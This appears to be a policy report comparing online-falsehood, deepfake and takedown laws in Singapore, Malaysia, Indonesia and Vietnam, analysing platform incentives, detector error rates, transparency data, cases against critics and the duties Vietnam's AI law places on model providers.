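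Experiments in other countries have found much smaller effects. Corrections of COVID-19 falsehoods lowered belief and willingness to share by about 5% to 12% in Brazil and India. They had even less effect in Britain, where few participants had believed the falsehoods. This somewhat supports the Singapore government's decision not to correct the Wong videos, if few Singaporeans believed them. In an experiment with 274 people, corrections still reduced misperceptions about mpox a day later.

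Suppose early and late viewers are equally likely to believe the bank clip. Removal prevents a share *s* of the views but does not correct the people who have already been misled. If a correction notice reaches every viewer, including those who saw the clip earlier, it corrects a share *e* of the people who would otherwise believe it. The notice leaves fewer people misled than removal if *e* is larger than *s*.

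If the platform acts after six hours, *s* is 63%, so a notice with the effects found in Brazil and India would do far worse than removal. After 26 hours, *s* is 14% and the two would do almost equally well. If official notices persuaded 80% of believers, they would do better than every removal in the table. The case for Singapore's approach therefore depends heavily on the share of believers that official notices persuade, which nobody has measured.

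The comparison also shows why the correction notice has to reach people who saw the post earlier. A notice that appears only on the post can persuade only some of the later viewers, while removal would have kept the post from all of them. In March 2026 the POFMA Office required someone to publish a correction in The Straits Times, and the opposition member Fadli Fawzi asked why notices on the posts were not enough, according to MDDI (2026). Newspaper readers may include people who had already seen the falsehood, or heard it from a friend, and would not open the post again.

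The comparison leaves out one advantage of corrections. If the minister is wrong and the recording is genuine, a correction leaves it available for others to examine, whereas removal takes it out of public debate. But a mistaken correction still does harm, because corrections can reduce belief in true news.

Less is known about labels on AI-generated content. Warning labels on misinformation are widely effective, according to a 2023 review by Cameron Martel and David Rand that Truong and colleagues cite. But the AI labels that Malaysia now requires do not warn viewers that a message is false, so we cannot infer from this evidence how many people they would protect from the bank clip.

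### Why a platform removes lawful posts

A company that considers only money will remove a post when the expected fine exceeds what the post earns. If a post earns US$1 and the fine is Indonesia's maximum of about US$29,000, the company will remove the post when the chance of having to pay is greater than 1 in 29,000. It would delete the post even if it were 99.99% sure that the post was lawful.

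The threshold is less extreme for most Indonesian fines, which are well below the maximum. For a fine of Rp62.5 million (about US$3,600), it is 1 in 3,600. The ministry fines a platform only after an order and a second warning letter, so a platform can leave doubtful posts up until it receives an order. But once an order arrives, the platform has about a dollar to gain from contesting it. A platform can also face costs much larger than a fine for one post. Malaysia's regulator is suing Google for US$600 million for allegedly failing to restrict harmful content on YouTube, according to Сизов.

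The calculation changes if a wrongful removal also costs the company something. If that cost is *C*, the company removes a post when

p > (v + C) / (F + C)

If each wrongful removal cost the company US$1,000, it would remove a post only when the chance that the post was unlawful exceeded about 1 in 30, rather than 1 in 29,000. If the cost equalled the fine for leaving an unlawful post up, the company would remove a post only if it was more likely than not to be unlawful. A fairly small penalty for wrongful removal would thus protect many lawful posts, but Malaysia's Online Safety Act has none.

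Real companies do not follow the simple version of this rule. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles, threatening penalties and a possible block of its services. According to Meta's case studies, the company temporarily restricted 23 of them in Vietnam and took no action on the other 77. A company that cared only about the fine would have restricted them all. Meta has made public commitments on human rights, and full compliance would have damaged its reputation, so in effect *C* was not zero. But these pages belonged to political organisations and activists, so people would have noticed their removal. Few would notice the removal of a parody by an unknown student, and the compliance rate of over 90% suggests that platforms rarely resist.

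Short deadlines make the problem worse. Truong and colleagues note that France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a strict removal deadline partly because platforms had to act before a judge could decide. The researchers recommend removing only obvious cases immediately. Platforms could show other posts to fewer people while they examine them. In the bank example, that would slow the panic without requiring a final decision by 2 am.

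### When the detector is wrong

Platforms use software to look for unlawful posts, and even a good detector makes many mistakes when such posts are rare. Take a million posts, of which 1,000 are unlawful. A detector that catches 95% of unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unlawful posts | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 lawful posts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

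Of the 10,940 flagged posts, 950 (about 9%) are unlawful, so a platform that removes them all will delete more than ten lawful posts for each unlawful one. Checking every flag by hand at one minute per post would take about 182 hours, so a platform would need 46 moderators to finish within four hours. For nine out of ten flags to be right without human checks, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 lawful posts.

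Meta's published figures suggest that its systems do better than this example. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which is less than a tenth of the 1% false alarm rate in the example. But Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts.

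The average also doesn't show how well the systems perform on rare types of content. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the same 1,000 unlawful posts in a million, a detector would flag 950 posts correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of the flags would still be mistakes. Political deepfakes are probably rare compared with spam, so Meta's 90% is a poor guide to how often a filter would be right about them. Meta also judges correctness by its own rules, which forbid much that is legal.

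In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide, 87% of them through automated detection, and reinstated about 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the second quarter, it removed 189 million and restored nearly 7.5 million (about 3.9%), according to Dawn's *TikTok removed 25.4m videos in Pakistan in second quarter of 2025*. It is hard to tell whether the increase came from more mistakes or more successful appeals. The true error rate is probably higher than either figure, because some people never challenge a removal.

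In one Malaysian case, Meta initially took down six news posts by mistake under its policy on restricted goods. Three had headlines about drug prices in Malaysia beside a picture of assorted pills, and another reported a US proposal to include a weight-loss drug in medical insurance, according to Meta's *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia*. The pictures of medicines probably made the news look like advertising. A filter for deepfakes of politicians could also wrongly remove a news report that shows a fake to debunk it.

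The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, collected comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in summer 2023 and checked the ones that later disappeared. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of these were legal, depending on the country and platform, according to figures that Truong and colleagues reproduce. Platforms did not necessarily remove them by mistake, since some commenters may have deleted their own comments and platforms can remove legal comments, such as spam, under their own rules. Nobody appears to have made a similar count in any of the four Southeast Asian countries.

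### What the platforms' reports add

Meta publishes how much content it hides in each country because of local law. The latest available figures for three of the four countries are these:

| Country and period | Items restricted | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, July to December 2025 | Over 27 million, of which about 24,000 after Komdigi reports | Gambling; the reported items also concerned regulated goods |
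| Malaysia, January to June 2025 | Over 13,000 after MCMC reports and over 270 after police reports | Gambling, hate speech, fraud, regulated goods |
| Vietnam, July to December 2025 | Over 5,300 after reports from the culture and public security ministries | Distorting, slanderous or insulting information |

These figures exclude anything Meta removed under its own rules, according to its page *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*. Meta also says there that when it restricts content in response to a legal request, it tells users in most cases which government or court asked. Posters in Malaysia and Vietnam may therefore learn more from Meta than from their own governments, but perhaps not when Meta removes a post under its own rules.

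In Indonesia, fewer than one in 1,000 of the items Meta restricted followed a report from the ministry. Local law required Meta to find and hide the gambling content itself, at scale, according to Meta's *Indonesia*. The ministry's total includes only about 199,000 items on Meta's platforms over 18 months, so it leaves out almost all of the automatic blocking, which is by far the largest effect of the Indonesian rules on Facebook and Instagram.

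Meta's accuracy figures cover removals under its own rules, not these blocks. If one in ten blocks were wrong, the same error rate as for those removals, Meta would have hidden 2.7 million lawful items from Indonesians in six months. The error rate for blocks could be much lower if the system mainly matches links to known gambling sites.

Meta reports that its worldwide total of restrictions under local law fell from 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the first half of 2025. The total fell again to just over 27 million in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta attributes both falls to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia, where they peaked in the first half of 2024. The published figures end ten weeks before the minister signed the four-hour rule for disinformation and hate speech, so they cannot show its effect.

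Meta restricted about 3,100 Facebook and Instagram pages and posts in Malaysia in the first half of 2023, according to VnExpress' *Meta, TikTok report jump in Malaysia govt requests to remove content* (2023), and more than 13,000 items two years later, according to Meta's *Malaysia*. Malaysia sent TikTok 2,606 removal requests in the first half of 2024, more than any other government, and Indonesia was second with 778, according to Social Media Today. Malaysia was first again a year later, with 5,141 requests, according to TechEconomy. The increase coincided with the new licence, but requests had already multiplied before it existed.

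These legal counts can leave out every removal a platform makes after a government request, as happened with Malaysia's requests to the blogging platform Tumblr. In the first half of 2025 Malaysia sent Tumblr 15 requests covering 383 sites. Tumblr removed content in response to all of them, but never solely because of the government's demand, according to *Government Takedown Demands*, a report by Tumblr's owner, Automattic. Automattic reports the same outcome for 95 requests from Malaysian agencies in the previous six months. This is good evidence that MCMC mostly reports material that breaks Tumblr's rules anyway.

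In Vietnam, Meta's figures help fill gaps in the government's totals. Meta's *Vietnam* lists all of the more than 5,300 items Meta hid under rules against information that distorts, slanders or insults. Meta would normally remove scams under its own rules, so the content it hides only because of Vietnamese law is mostly about someone's reputation. The number is up from just over 3,200 in the half-year covered by Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024), when it had already risen for the fifth time in a row.

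Meta's number is also hard to reconcile with the Vietnamese government's. The broadcasting department's count of individual items for the first half of 2026 is less than half of Meta's count for the previous six months, even though the department's figure had risen over the year. The department probably leaves out demands from the police, which Meta includes, although removals may instead have peaked in late 2025. If the department does leave out police demands, the 94% compliance rate does not cover the demands of the ministry with the strongest powers.

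In Singapore, Meta reports to the regulator, IMDA, how much locally created content it has acted on in several categories of harm. Its reports for April 2024 to March 2025, including the one on Instagram, measure how the company enforces its own policies, not how it responds to government orders. Every POFMA direction so far has required a notice, so the useful figures would be how many people saw each notice and how many of them had already seen the falsehood. Platforms could supply the first figure from their own records, and a survey could test whether the notice changed anyone's mind.

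## Use against critics, opponents and the press

Official totals rarely record whose posts came down, so the evidence of political use comes mainly from individual cases, most of which do not involve AI. Rights groups and recipients of orders publicise many of these cases and have reason to choose the worst. The cases can show that a government has used a power against criticism, but not how often.

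### Singapore: corrections to named critics

*Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024), in The Straits Times, counts 163 POFMA orders issued by ministers and officials in the law's first five years. Three recipients received 60 of them (37%). Alex Tan, a dissident who moved to Australia, received 27, counting those issued to pages he ran. The Online Citizen and its successor, Gutzy Asia, received 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, who leads the opposition Reform Party, received 12.

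The share that went to critics must be higher than 37%, because the Singapore Democratic Party, a Progress Singapore Party politician and several activists also received orders. Goh did not sort the other 103 orders by type of recipient. CIVICUS Monitor, a tracker of civic freedoms run by an international alliance of civil society groups, describes the law's targets as "overwhelmingly" human rights defenders and government critics. That may be right, but 37% is too low to prove it. Classifying every order would settle the point, and could be done with *POFMA Tracker*, a running database by the independent journalist Kirsten Han.

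The pattern is clearer for declared online locations, the sites and pages that are not allowed to earn money in Singapore. A list by the POFMA Office (2025) included 17 that belonged to four operators: The Online Citizen, Gutzy Asia, Jeyaretnam and the Transformative Justice Collective, which campaigns against the death penalty.

There are two explanations for this. Carol Soon, a researcher at the Institute of Policy Studies, told Goh that falsehoods exist in many parts of the internet, but that the government generally acts against prominent political figures and activists, which she took as a sign that it recognises their influence. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, pointed out that little could be done about anonymous messages during the pandemic because there was nobody to send an order to. A law that works best against identifiable people will reach local critics more often than anonymous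 networks, even if no minister intends this.

The Online Citizen's recent cases show how much a correction can cost. On 23 March 2026 its editor, Terry Xu, received a correction direction over an article on the reappointment of the Attorney-General, Lucien Wong. The authorities identified three statements as false. Xu had to put notices on the site and its social media pages and buy a quarter-page notice in The Straits Times for S$10,400. It was the first time the government had used its power to require a newspaper notice. Three days later he received a second direction, which also required a newspaper notice, over an article about Singaporeans alleged to be serving in the Israeli army. He complied with both, according to CIVICUS Monitor.

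In June the digital minister made two more of Xu's sites "declared online locations" until mid-2028. The reason, according to MDDI's *The Online Citizen's (TOC) Alternate Website and Heidoh's Website made Declared Online* (2026), was that he had set them up to earn advertising revenue he could no longer earn from his main site. The ministry said the sites could stay open. But advertisers must now avoid them and nobody may support them financially, which is a serious restriction for a small news outlet. Xu also owes two ministers S$574,462.50 in defamation damages and costs over an article on luxury property. That case was not brought under POFMA, but the ministers had first demanded that he remove the article.

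East Asia Forum, an academic policy site based in Australia, received a correction direction on 22 January 2025 over its article "Singapore's new prime minister entangled in old politics". The government disputed the article's claims about the misuse of state resources, the conduct of prosecutors and the rules for ministers. The POFMA Office's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2025) gives the government's standard reply to critics, which is that the recipient doesn't have to take down or edit the article, and readers can compare both versions and "draw their own conclusions".

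In August 2025, the American comedian Sammy Obeid posted that Singapore's regulator, IMDA, had made him cut every reference to Israel, Palestine and Gaza from his script and then rejected it anyway. The government called this false and directed him to attach a correction notice, which he refused to do. Three days after the direction, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, ordered Meta and X to show the notice themselves, according to MDDI's *Minister for Digital Development and Information Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted* (2025). The posts stayed up, but Teo was ruling on a complaint about IMDA, which answers to her ministry.

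The reply that posts stay up is accurate for correction directions, and it is the best argument for Singapore's system. It covers less than it seems to, however:

- In February 2020 the government made Facebook hide Alex Tan's entire States Times Review page from users in Singapore. Facebook called the order disproportionate.
- In June 2023 access providers blocked Asia Sentinel, a US-based news site, because it had not complied with a correction direction.
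- In early 2024 the opposition politician Leong Mun Wai deleted his post after a direction and resigned as his party's secretary-general to "take responsibility".
- In 2025 the authorities had Facebook posts by foreigners removed under the election law, according to CIVICUS Monitor.

Since March 2026 the government has also prosecuted people. Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a critic who posts on TikTok, faces six charges over four videos, including three under POFMA for communicating false statements. He had posted the notice the government required in 2025, so complying with a direction does not protect someone from prosecution over what they said.

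The second case concerns Kokila Annamalai, who campaigns against the death penalty. In October 2024 she posted about a prisoner on death row. According to Tan (2026), in *Activist Kokila Annamalai charged over failing to comply with POFMA correction direction*, she claimed that the state schedules and postpones executions arbitrarily, and that it does not bear the legal burden of proving a drug trafficking charge. Her second claim shows how hard it can be to separate fact from legal argument. Singapore's drug law presumes that someone carrying more than a set quantity is trafficking and leaves it to the accused to rebut this. Her claim is too sweeping, but it is recognisable as a criticism of that rule.

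Annamalai refused to post the notice and published an article explaining why. The authorities charged her in April 2026, and Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and CIVICUS called on them to drop the case. She contested the charge in October in the first trial of its kind, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026). It is unclear whether the court has reached a verdict.

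None of the government's statements on these cases mentions AI.

### Malaysia: 713 deepfakes of party leaders

In Malaysia, platforms took down 713 deepfakes or doctored images of party leaders between 1 January 2025 and 15 September 2026, about 35 a month, at the request of the regulator, MCMC. This is the best figure on political content in the country. If Malaysia's total deepfake removals ran at a steady rate, roughly one in twelve involved a party leader.

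The figure came from the communications ministry's written answer to Afnan Hamimi Taib Azamuddean, an opposition member of parliament, who had asked how many complaints there were about such content and what action followed. As reported by Astro Awani, the answer gave the number of removals but not the number of complaints. The ministry also said enforcement was not selective because MCMC relies on the law, the elements of the offence, facts and evidence, regardless of anyone's political beliefs, position or background.

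This describes how officials are supposed to decide. The ministry did not publish a breakdown by party, which would be evidence of how they decide in practice. It also did not say how many of the 713 items were investment scams, fake confessions or harmless jokes.

In July 2015 Malaysia's MCMC blocked Sarawak Report, a London-based site that had published documents about money missing from the state investment fund 1MDB, saying its content could threaten national stability. The block lasted until the government changed in May 2018. Courts later convicted the former prime minister, Najib Razak, in cases arising from the scandal. The case did not involve AI, and a different government was in power, but it shows that officials can cite stability to block reporting that is largely right.

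Removal requests, unlike blocks on whole sites, are not visible to readers, so the small number of documented Malaysian cases is weak evidence that few exist.

### Indonesia: a massacre of facts and a meme

In June 2025 Indonesia's culture minister, Fadli Zon, called the mass rapes during the May 1998 riots a "rumour". An official task force had recorded 85 cases of rape, sexual assault and abuse that year, counting only victims who were willing to testify, according to The Star's *Indonesian minister faces backlash after calling 1998 mass rape a ‘rumour’* (2025).

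Two accounts on X responded. Perupadata, a data visualisation company, wrote on 15 June that the minister was ignoring a dark record, and cited 152 victims, 20 of whom had died. Two days later the history outlet Neohistoria posted a thread recalling that Wiranto, the armed forces commander in 1998, had made a similar denial. On 18 June X emailed both to say that the digital ministry, Komdigi, had reported their posts for breaking Indonesian law. The emails did not identify the law or the offending passage, according to Damai Coalition's *Stop Arbitrary Takedowns* (2025), a statement by 16 civil society groups.

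Perupadata's figures are higher than the task force's, and the government asked for the posts to be removed. If it thought the figures wrong, it could have published its own next to them, which is the argument for a Singapore-style correction. Alaidrus's *Harmful Content or Hard Truths?* reports that Perupadata's founder, Imam Safingi, refused to delete his post and that the ministry made no further demand.

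X also sent notices to Zakki Amali, a researcher who had posted about nickel mining in the Raja Ampat islands, and to the account MF_Rais, over a post on Indonesia's trade negotiations with the United States. Neither topic resembles gambling, pornography or fraud, which make up almost all the removals that the ministry itemises.

Mediodecci Lustarini, the official who oversees the programme, told Alaidrus that the targeted posts concerned "sensitive issues of race, religion and ethnicity". Neohistoria's founder, Daniel Limantara, accepts that his post touched on ethnicity, because the attackers had singled out Chinese Indonesian women, but says it was historical fact, not hate speech. Mediodecci's explanation fits the post about trade even less well. Mediodecci denied that the programme eliminates free speech, and the ministry did not disclose its reasons for the two requests about 1998.

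Other government institutions had reported both posts, but Komdigi shared responsibility for the requests because it had checked the reports before contacting X. In the first half of 2025 it sent 186,496 requests of all kinds, and platforms processed 76.3% of them, leaving about 44,000 unprocessed. Its compliance system, SAMAN, was still in a trial phase. Refusing has since become more expensive, and X would now have four hours to remove the same posts if an official called them hate speech.

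*Kepmen Kominfo No. 522* (2025), a policy paper by Indonesia's Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI), warns that the virality index in SAMAN's fines makes popular, informative posts expensive to keep up. The index makes sense for scams, where more viewers mean more possible victims, but not for accurate investigations, which inform more people as they spread.

In late August 2025, protests in Indonesia over lawmakers' allowances turned violent after a police vehicle killed a motorcycle taxi driver. On 30 August, TikTok switched off live streaming in the country for several days. The company called this a voluntary safety measure, and the digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had not asked for it.

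No public evidence contradicts her. But officials had pressed TikTok and Meta that same week to moderate protest content more actively, so TikTok knew what the government wanted. In October the ministry suspended TikTok's registration until it handed over more data about live streaming during the protests. Live streams can spread calls to loot a house, and they can also record what the police do. Switching them all off affected both uses. Nobody could appeal, because officially there was no order.

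Indonesia's clearest AI case is the May 2025 arrest of an art student from the Bandung Institute of Technology over an AI-generated image of President Prabowo kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. The national police relied on two offences in the 2008 electronic information law, indecent content and manipulating data so that it appears authentic. The second carries up to 12 years in prison. After protests and an apology, the police released her within a week so that she could continue her studies. It is unclear whether they ever formally closed the case.

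Al Farisi and Ramadhan (2026) report in *SAFENet reveals rising trend in intimidation, attacks on critical group* that Nenden Sekar Arum of SAFEnet cited the restriction of Magdalene's posts as an example of government requests that, combined with intimidation, encourage self-censorship. SAFEnet recorded 907 digital attacks and security incidents in 2025, up from 330 in 2024. These are mostly complaints from victims, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and the figure does not count takedowns.

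### Vietnam: the post and the person

Vietnam's government treats much criticism as a crime, so people who post it often risk worse than having it removed. In February 2025 a Hanoi court sentenced Truong Huy San, a well-known journalist who writes as Huy Duc, to 30 months in prison over 13 Facebook posts. The charge was abusing democratic freedoms under Article 331 of the Penal Code, an offence that does not depend on the use of AI. Human Rights Watch counted at least 124 people convicted under that article between 2018 and February 2025.

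Vietnam's government usually responds to such reports by saying that it punishes people only for breaking the law, not for their opinions. This does little to rebut the reports in Article 331 cases, because the article makes it an offence to use a freedom in a way that harms the interests of the state.

The best evidence about removals comes from Meta, which took no action on 77 of the 100 political and activist pages and profiles that the Ministry of Public Security wanted it to restrict in August 2026. Earlier in the year, platforms had refused fewer than 6% of the broadcasting department's demands. The two figures cover different kinds of demand, but the gap suggests that a company objects to a far larger share of demands when the targets are political and it examines them one by one.

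### What the label "AI" changes

AI is central to few of these cases.

| Case | Government action | AI-generated content? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore: The Online Citizen, East Asia Forum, Obeid, Annamalai | Correction directions, and in one case a prosecution | No sign of it |
| Malaysia: 713 items on party leaders | Removal requests | Yes, or edited images |
| Malaysia: Sarawak Report | Site blocked | No |
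| Indonesia: posts on 1998, nickel and trade | Removal requests | No sign of it |
| Indonesia: image of two presidents | Arrest | Yes |
| Indonesia: TikTok live streaming | None, officially | Only in part of the background |
| Vietnam: Huy Duc | Prison sentence | No |
| Vietnam: 100 pages and profiles | Demand to restrict them | Not stated |

Governments can suppress criticism without mentioning AI, but labelling content as AI-generated can make a weak case for removal easier to make. Under Vietnam's AI clause and Singapore's election ban, officials do not have to assess harm or public interest, as they must for other falsehoods. Moderators at a Malaysian platform who receive a request about a "deepfake" are likely to think of scams and fake nudes, which few of them would want to defend.

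The student's image shows how the label can lead police to treat satire as forgery. If she had drawn the two presidents in ink, nobody could have accused her of making data appear authentic. The police treated the photographic look of her AI-generated joke as the offence. Yet the image worked as political comment because viewers knew the scene had not happened. A fair test would be whether a reasonable viewer would take the picture for a record of a real event, in line with POFMA's definition of a statement of fact.

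Genuine footage can also be labelled a deepfake. Shortly before the August 2025 protests, a clip spread in which the Indonesian finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, appeared to call teachers a burden on the state. She replied that she had never said it, and that the video was a deepfake and an incomplete excerpt from a real speech. A clip can be both. Platforms had good reason to remove the invented sentence, but her actual remarks, about whether the state budget should cover all of teachers' pay, were a legitimate subject of public anger, and posts of the real excerpt could have been removed along with the fake.

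Platforms often cannot tell a real clip from a fake one. Each round of copying and compression removes some of the traces that detection software looks for, and the person who filmed the original may be afraid to come forward. The office that reports the clip may be the only party that claims to know whether it is real, and may also be the one the clip embarrasses. Requiring governments to specify in every request which words or images are false, and how they know, could reduce this risk. If the speech took place, the full recording would usually be enough evidence.

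### What would prove selective enforcement

A count of removed posts cannot prove bias by itself. Suppose that 500 of Malaysia's 713 items showed government leaders and 213 showed opposition leaders. This invented split would suggest that the regulator was protecting the government, but the table shows why it would not be enough to prove it.

| | Government leaders | Opposition leaders |
|---|---|---|
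| Fakes removed | 500 | 213 |
| Comparable fakes left up, version A | 200 | 85 |
| Share removed, version A | 71% | 71% |
| Comparable fakes left up, version B | 200 | 787 |
| Share removed, version B | 71% | 21% |

In version A, people make more fakes of those in power, and MCMC treats both sides alike. In version B, a fake of a government leader is more than three times as likely to be removed as a fake of an opposition leader. Distinguishing the two versions requires the number of comparable posts that MCMC left alone, broken down by target. Complaint figures would help estimate that number, but the ministry's answer left them out.

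Posts are comparable only if they contain the same kind of content and appeared on the same platform, in the same period and to a similar audience. Comparing an investment scam that uses a minister's face with a parody of an opposition leader would be misleading. The breakdown also needs to show whether each post is favourable or hostile to its target, because a fake of the prime minister can help or hurt the government.

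Researchers can also look at pairs of similar posts, one critical of the government and one not, where the government had only one removed. If politics played no part, the critical post would be the one removed in about half the pairs. In a set of ten pairs, it would be removed in all ten by chance about once in 1,000 times, but in seven or more about one time in six, so a few striking examples do not prove political bias.

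In Indonesia, Neohistoria published similar content about 1998 on Facebook in 2020 and received no takedown request. Zakki Amali had often posted about nickel, but he received a request only when the subject was trending nationally. These cases suggest that the ministry reacted to public attention rather than to a change in the content.

This doesn't yet prove political bias, because an even-handed regulator would also give priority to widely seen posts, and Neohistoria's two posts appeared on different platforms. The decisive comparison would be with posts that repeated the minister's denial of the rapes to an audience of similar size. If officials asked X to remove posts on only one side of the argument, that would be strong evidence of selective enforcement.

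Researchers also need to know who complained, because an official who judged every report fairly would still remove mostly criticism if most reports came from the people criticised. Government institutions, for example, reported the posts about 1998.

### Who publishes enough to test it

Of the four countries, only Singapore comes close to publishing enough for outsiders to check whether orders single out critics, and only for orders under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA). In each case, the government identifies the recipient and the disputed statements and publishes its own version of the facts. The POFMA Office's *Registry of Declared Online Locations under POFMA* names each site and page. Outsiders can check whether a statement was false, count recipients and look for similar falsehoods that did not lead to a direction.

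Critics still cannot see which falsehoods ministers considered and let pass. A 2021 case shows the kind of information they lack. Singapore's home affairs ministry wrote to eight people and a Facebook page that had misquoted its minister, K. Shanmugam. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, and only the activist Jolovan Wham, who did not, received a direction. That is a neutral reason for treating him differently. If the ministry published all such letters, critics could see whether it gives everyone the same chance to apologise or correct their posts.

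Singapore publishes only summaries for posts that the police hide under the Online Criminal Harms Act, so the same test would fail for those posts. Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam publish totals that do not show whom the removed posts criticised, and the Indonesian ministry declined to give Alaidrus more detailed data. Nobody outside government can currently prove that enforcement in these three countries is selective, nor can the governments prove that it is not.

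### The four tests applied

The table applies the four tests to the law and to the way governments have used it.

| Test | Singapore | Malaysia | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Independent decision | No under POFMA | Partly | No | No |
| Effective appeal | Partly | Against instructions, not requests | No | Hardly |
| Proportionate measure | Usually | No gradation in the Act | Often not | Often not |

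Vietnam's system is the clearest case of overreach. The law covers true statements and insults to leaders, the police decide what violates it, and a person can lose their account and then be jailed for the same post. Geoblocking hides the post only in Vietnam, but that is where its intended readers are. The AI clause added little to the powers the police already had to suppress criticism.

Indonesia also fails, although people there have more scope to challenge takedowns. Safingi kept his post up, rights groups publish their own counts, and two high courts have taken up parts of the system. The requests about the 1998 rapes are the strongest single piece of evidence from any of the four countries. The posts concerned a documented event and contradicted a serving minister. The request reached X within three days, and nobody would say which law the posts broke. The government could remove gambling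 sites without the vague categories that made these requests possible.

Singapore's corrections are a mild measure, but the decision to issue them is not independent, because the minister responsible for the criticised agency can decide that the criticism is false. Urgency is the usual justification for acting without a judge, and it is a good one for a false report that a train station has closed. But The Online Citizen received its two March 2026 directions two and three weeks after publication, and Goh found an average delay of about six days. A judge could have decided slow cases like these first. The prosecutions and limits on income go further than correcting a falsehood requires, and so far they have fallen mainly on persistent critics.

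Malaysia is the hardest to judge. Its regulator is more removed from politics than a Singaporean minister is, and its Federal Court has protected satire from prosecution. But most removals happen through requests, which neither the court's ruling nor the tribunal covers. The 713 items could reflect a service provided to politicians of every party or quiet favouritism towards some of them. Figures for complaints, removals and refusals by party would do much to show which.

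## What the rules require of AI model providers

The company whose video model made the fake bank announcement could have refused the request, so governments have a reason to put duties on model providers as well as platforms. Of the four countries, only Vietnam has passed an AI law that imposes such duties. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have to fit model providers into definitions written for websites, platforms and telecoms companies.

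### Whether existing definitions cover the provider

POFMA's definition of an "internet intermediary" covers services that give users access to material from third parties, transmit such material or display search results. The Act's examples include social networks, search engines and video-sharing services. A video model generates its own clips, so its maker probably falls outside the definition. A chatbot that searches the web and passes on what it finds fits the definition better.

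A minister could instead treat the provider as the person who communicated the falsehood. Under the Act, a statement is communicated if even one internet user in Singapore can access it. If a chatbot told a depositor that the bank was about to close, the minister could argue that the provider had made a false statement and must correct it. The argument is weaker for the video, because the provider delivered it only to the man who asked for it, and he knew it was false. No minister appears to have tried either argument.

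Two offences in POFMA come closer to covering tools. It is an offence to make a bot with the intention of spreading falsehoods in Singapore or enabling others to do so, and to take payment for a service while knowing that someone will use it to spread falsehoods there. A company that rents out networks of fake accounts could commit either offence, but the maker of a general video model normally has neither the required intention nor the required knowledge.

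Singapore's newer laws do not fill this gap, because the election ban and the law behind the Online Safety Commission are aimed at those who post or carry content rather than those who make AI tools.

Malaysia's licence for large platforms covers social media and messaging services. A standalone video generator is neither, however popular, so MCMC cannot order its maker to delete anything under the Online Safety Act. MCMC can instruct network companies to restrict access to the generator, which is a much broader measure. A provider that adds a public feed for users' clips could become a licensed platform, but its duties would then concern the feed.

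Indonesia requires online services that count as "private electronic system operators" to register with the ministry. This category is the broadest of the three and includes most AI services. In November 2025 the ministry named OpenAI, as the operator of ChatGPT, among 25 operators that had not registered. The list also included the Wikimedia Foundation, whose login page the ministry later blocked. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since registered. The four-hour rule for disinformation applies to platforms that carry users' posts, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot whose answers only the user sees.

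| Country | Closest existing category | Does it cover the maker of the video model? | What the government could do about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | POFMA's "internet intermediary" | Probably not | Little under POFMA, unless the provider itself communicates a falsehood |
| Malaysia | Licensed service | No, unless it also runs a large social media or messaging service | Have network companies restrict access |
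| Indonesia | Private electronic system operator | Yes, if it offers a site or app in Indonesia | Demand registration and safeguards, or block the service |
| Vietnam | Provider under the AI law | Yes | Require marking and incident reports, or suspend the system |

All four countries' approaches work best against companies that run their models as online services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to generate content on their own computer, without relying on a service that a government could block.

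### Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the AI law on 10 December 2025, the same day as the new cybersecurity law. The AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. It distinguishes several roles, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer designs, trains or fine-tunes a model and directly controls its methods, training data or parameters. A provider, which the firm calls a "supplier", puts an AI system on the market under its own name, even if someone else built it, so a Hanoi start-up that sells a foreign video model under its own brand is a provider.

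A deployer uses an AI system for professional, commercial or service purposes. The definition excludes personal and non-commercial use. The man who made the bank clip is probably a deployer under the AI law if he wanted advertising revenue, but probably not if he made it as a prank. In that case, the police could still pursue him under the cybersecurity law.

Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026, adds the details. The main duties would apply to the bank clip as follows.

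| Duty | Who has it | Bank clip |
|---|---|---|
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-made audio, images and video | Provider | The company marks the file when the model generates it |
| Tell the public that realistic content is AI-made | Deployer | The man labels the clip, if he acts commercially |
| Send a preliminary report on a serious incident within 72 hours if urgent, otherwise within five working days | Provider and deployer | A report may be due if the clip causes serious losses or disorder |
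| Keep a legal contact point in Vietnam | Foreign provider of a high-risk system | Probably does not apply |

The technical mark is meant for software, unlike the label, which is for viewers. The marking duty does not cover text, so a fake press release about the bank needs no mark. Deployers must still notify readers if AI-made text could mislead them about whether an event is real.

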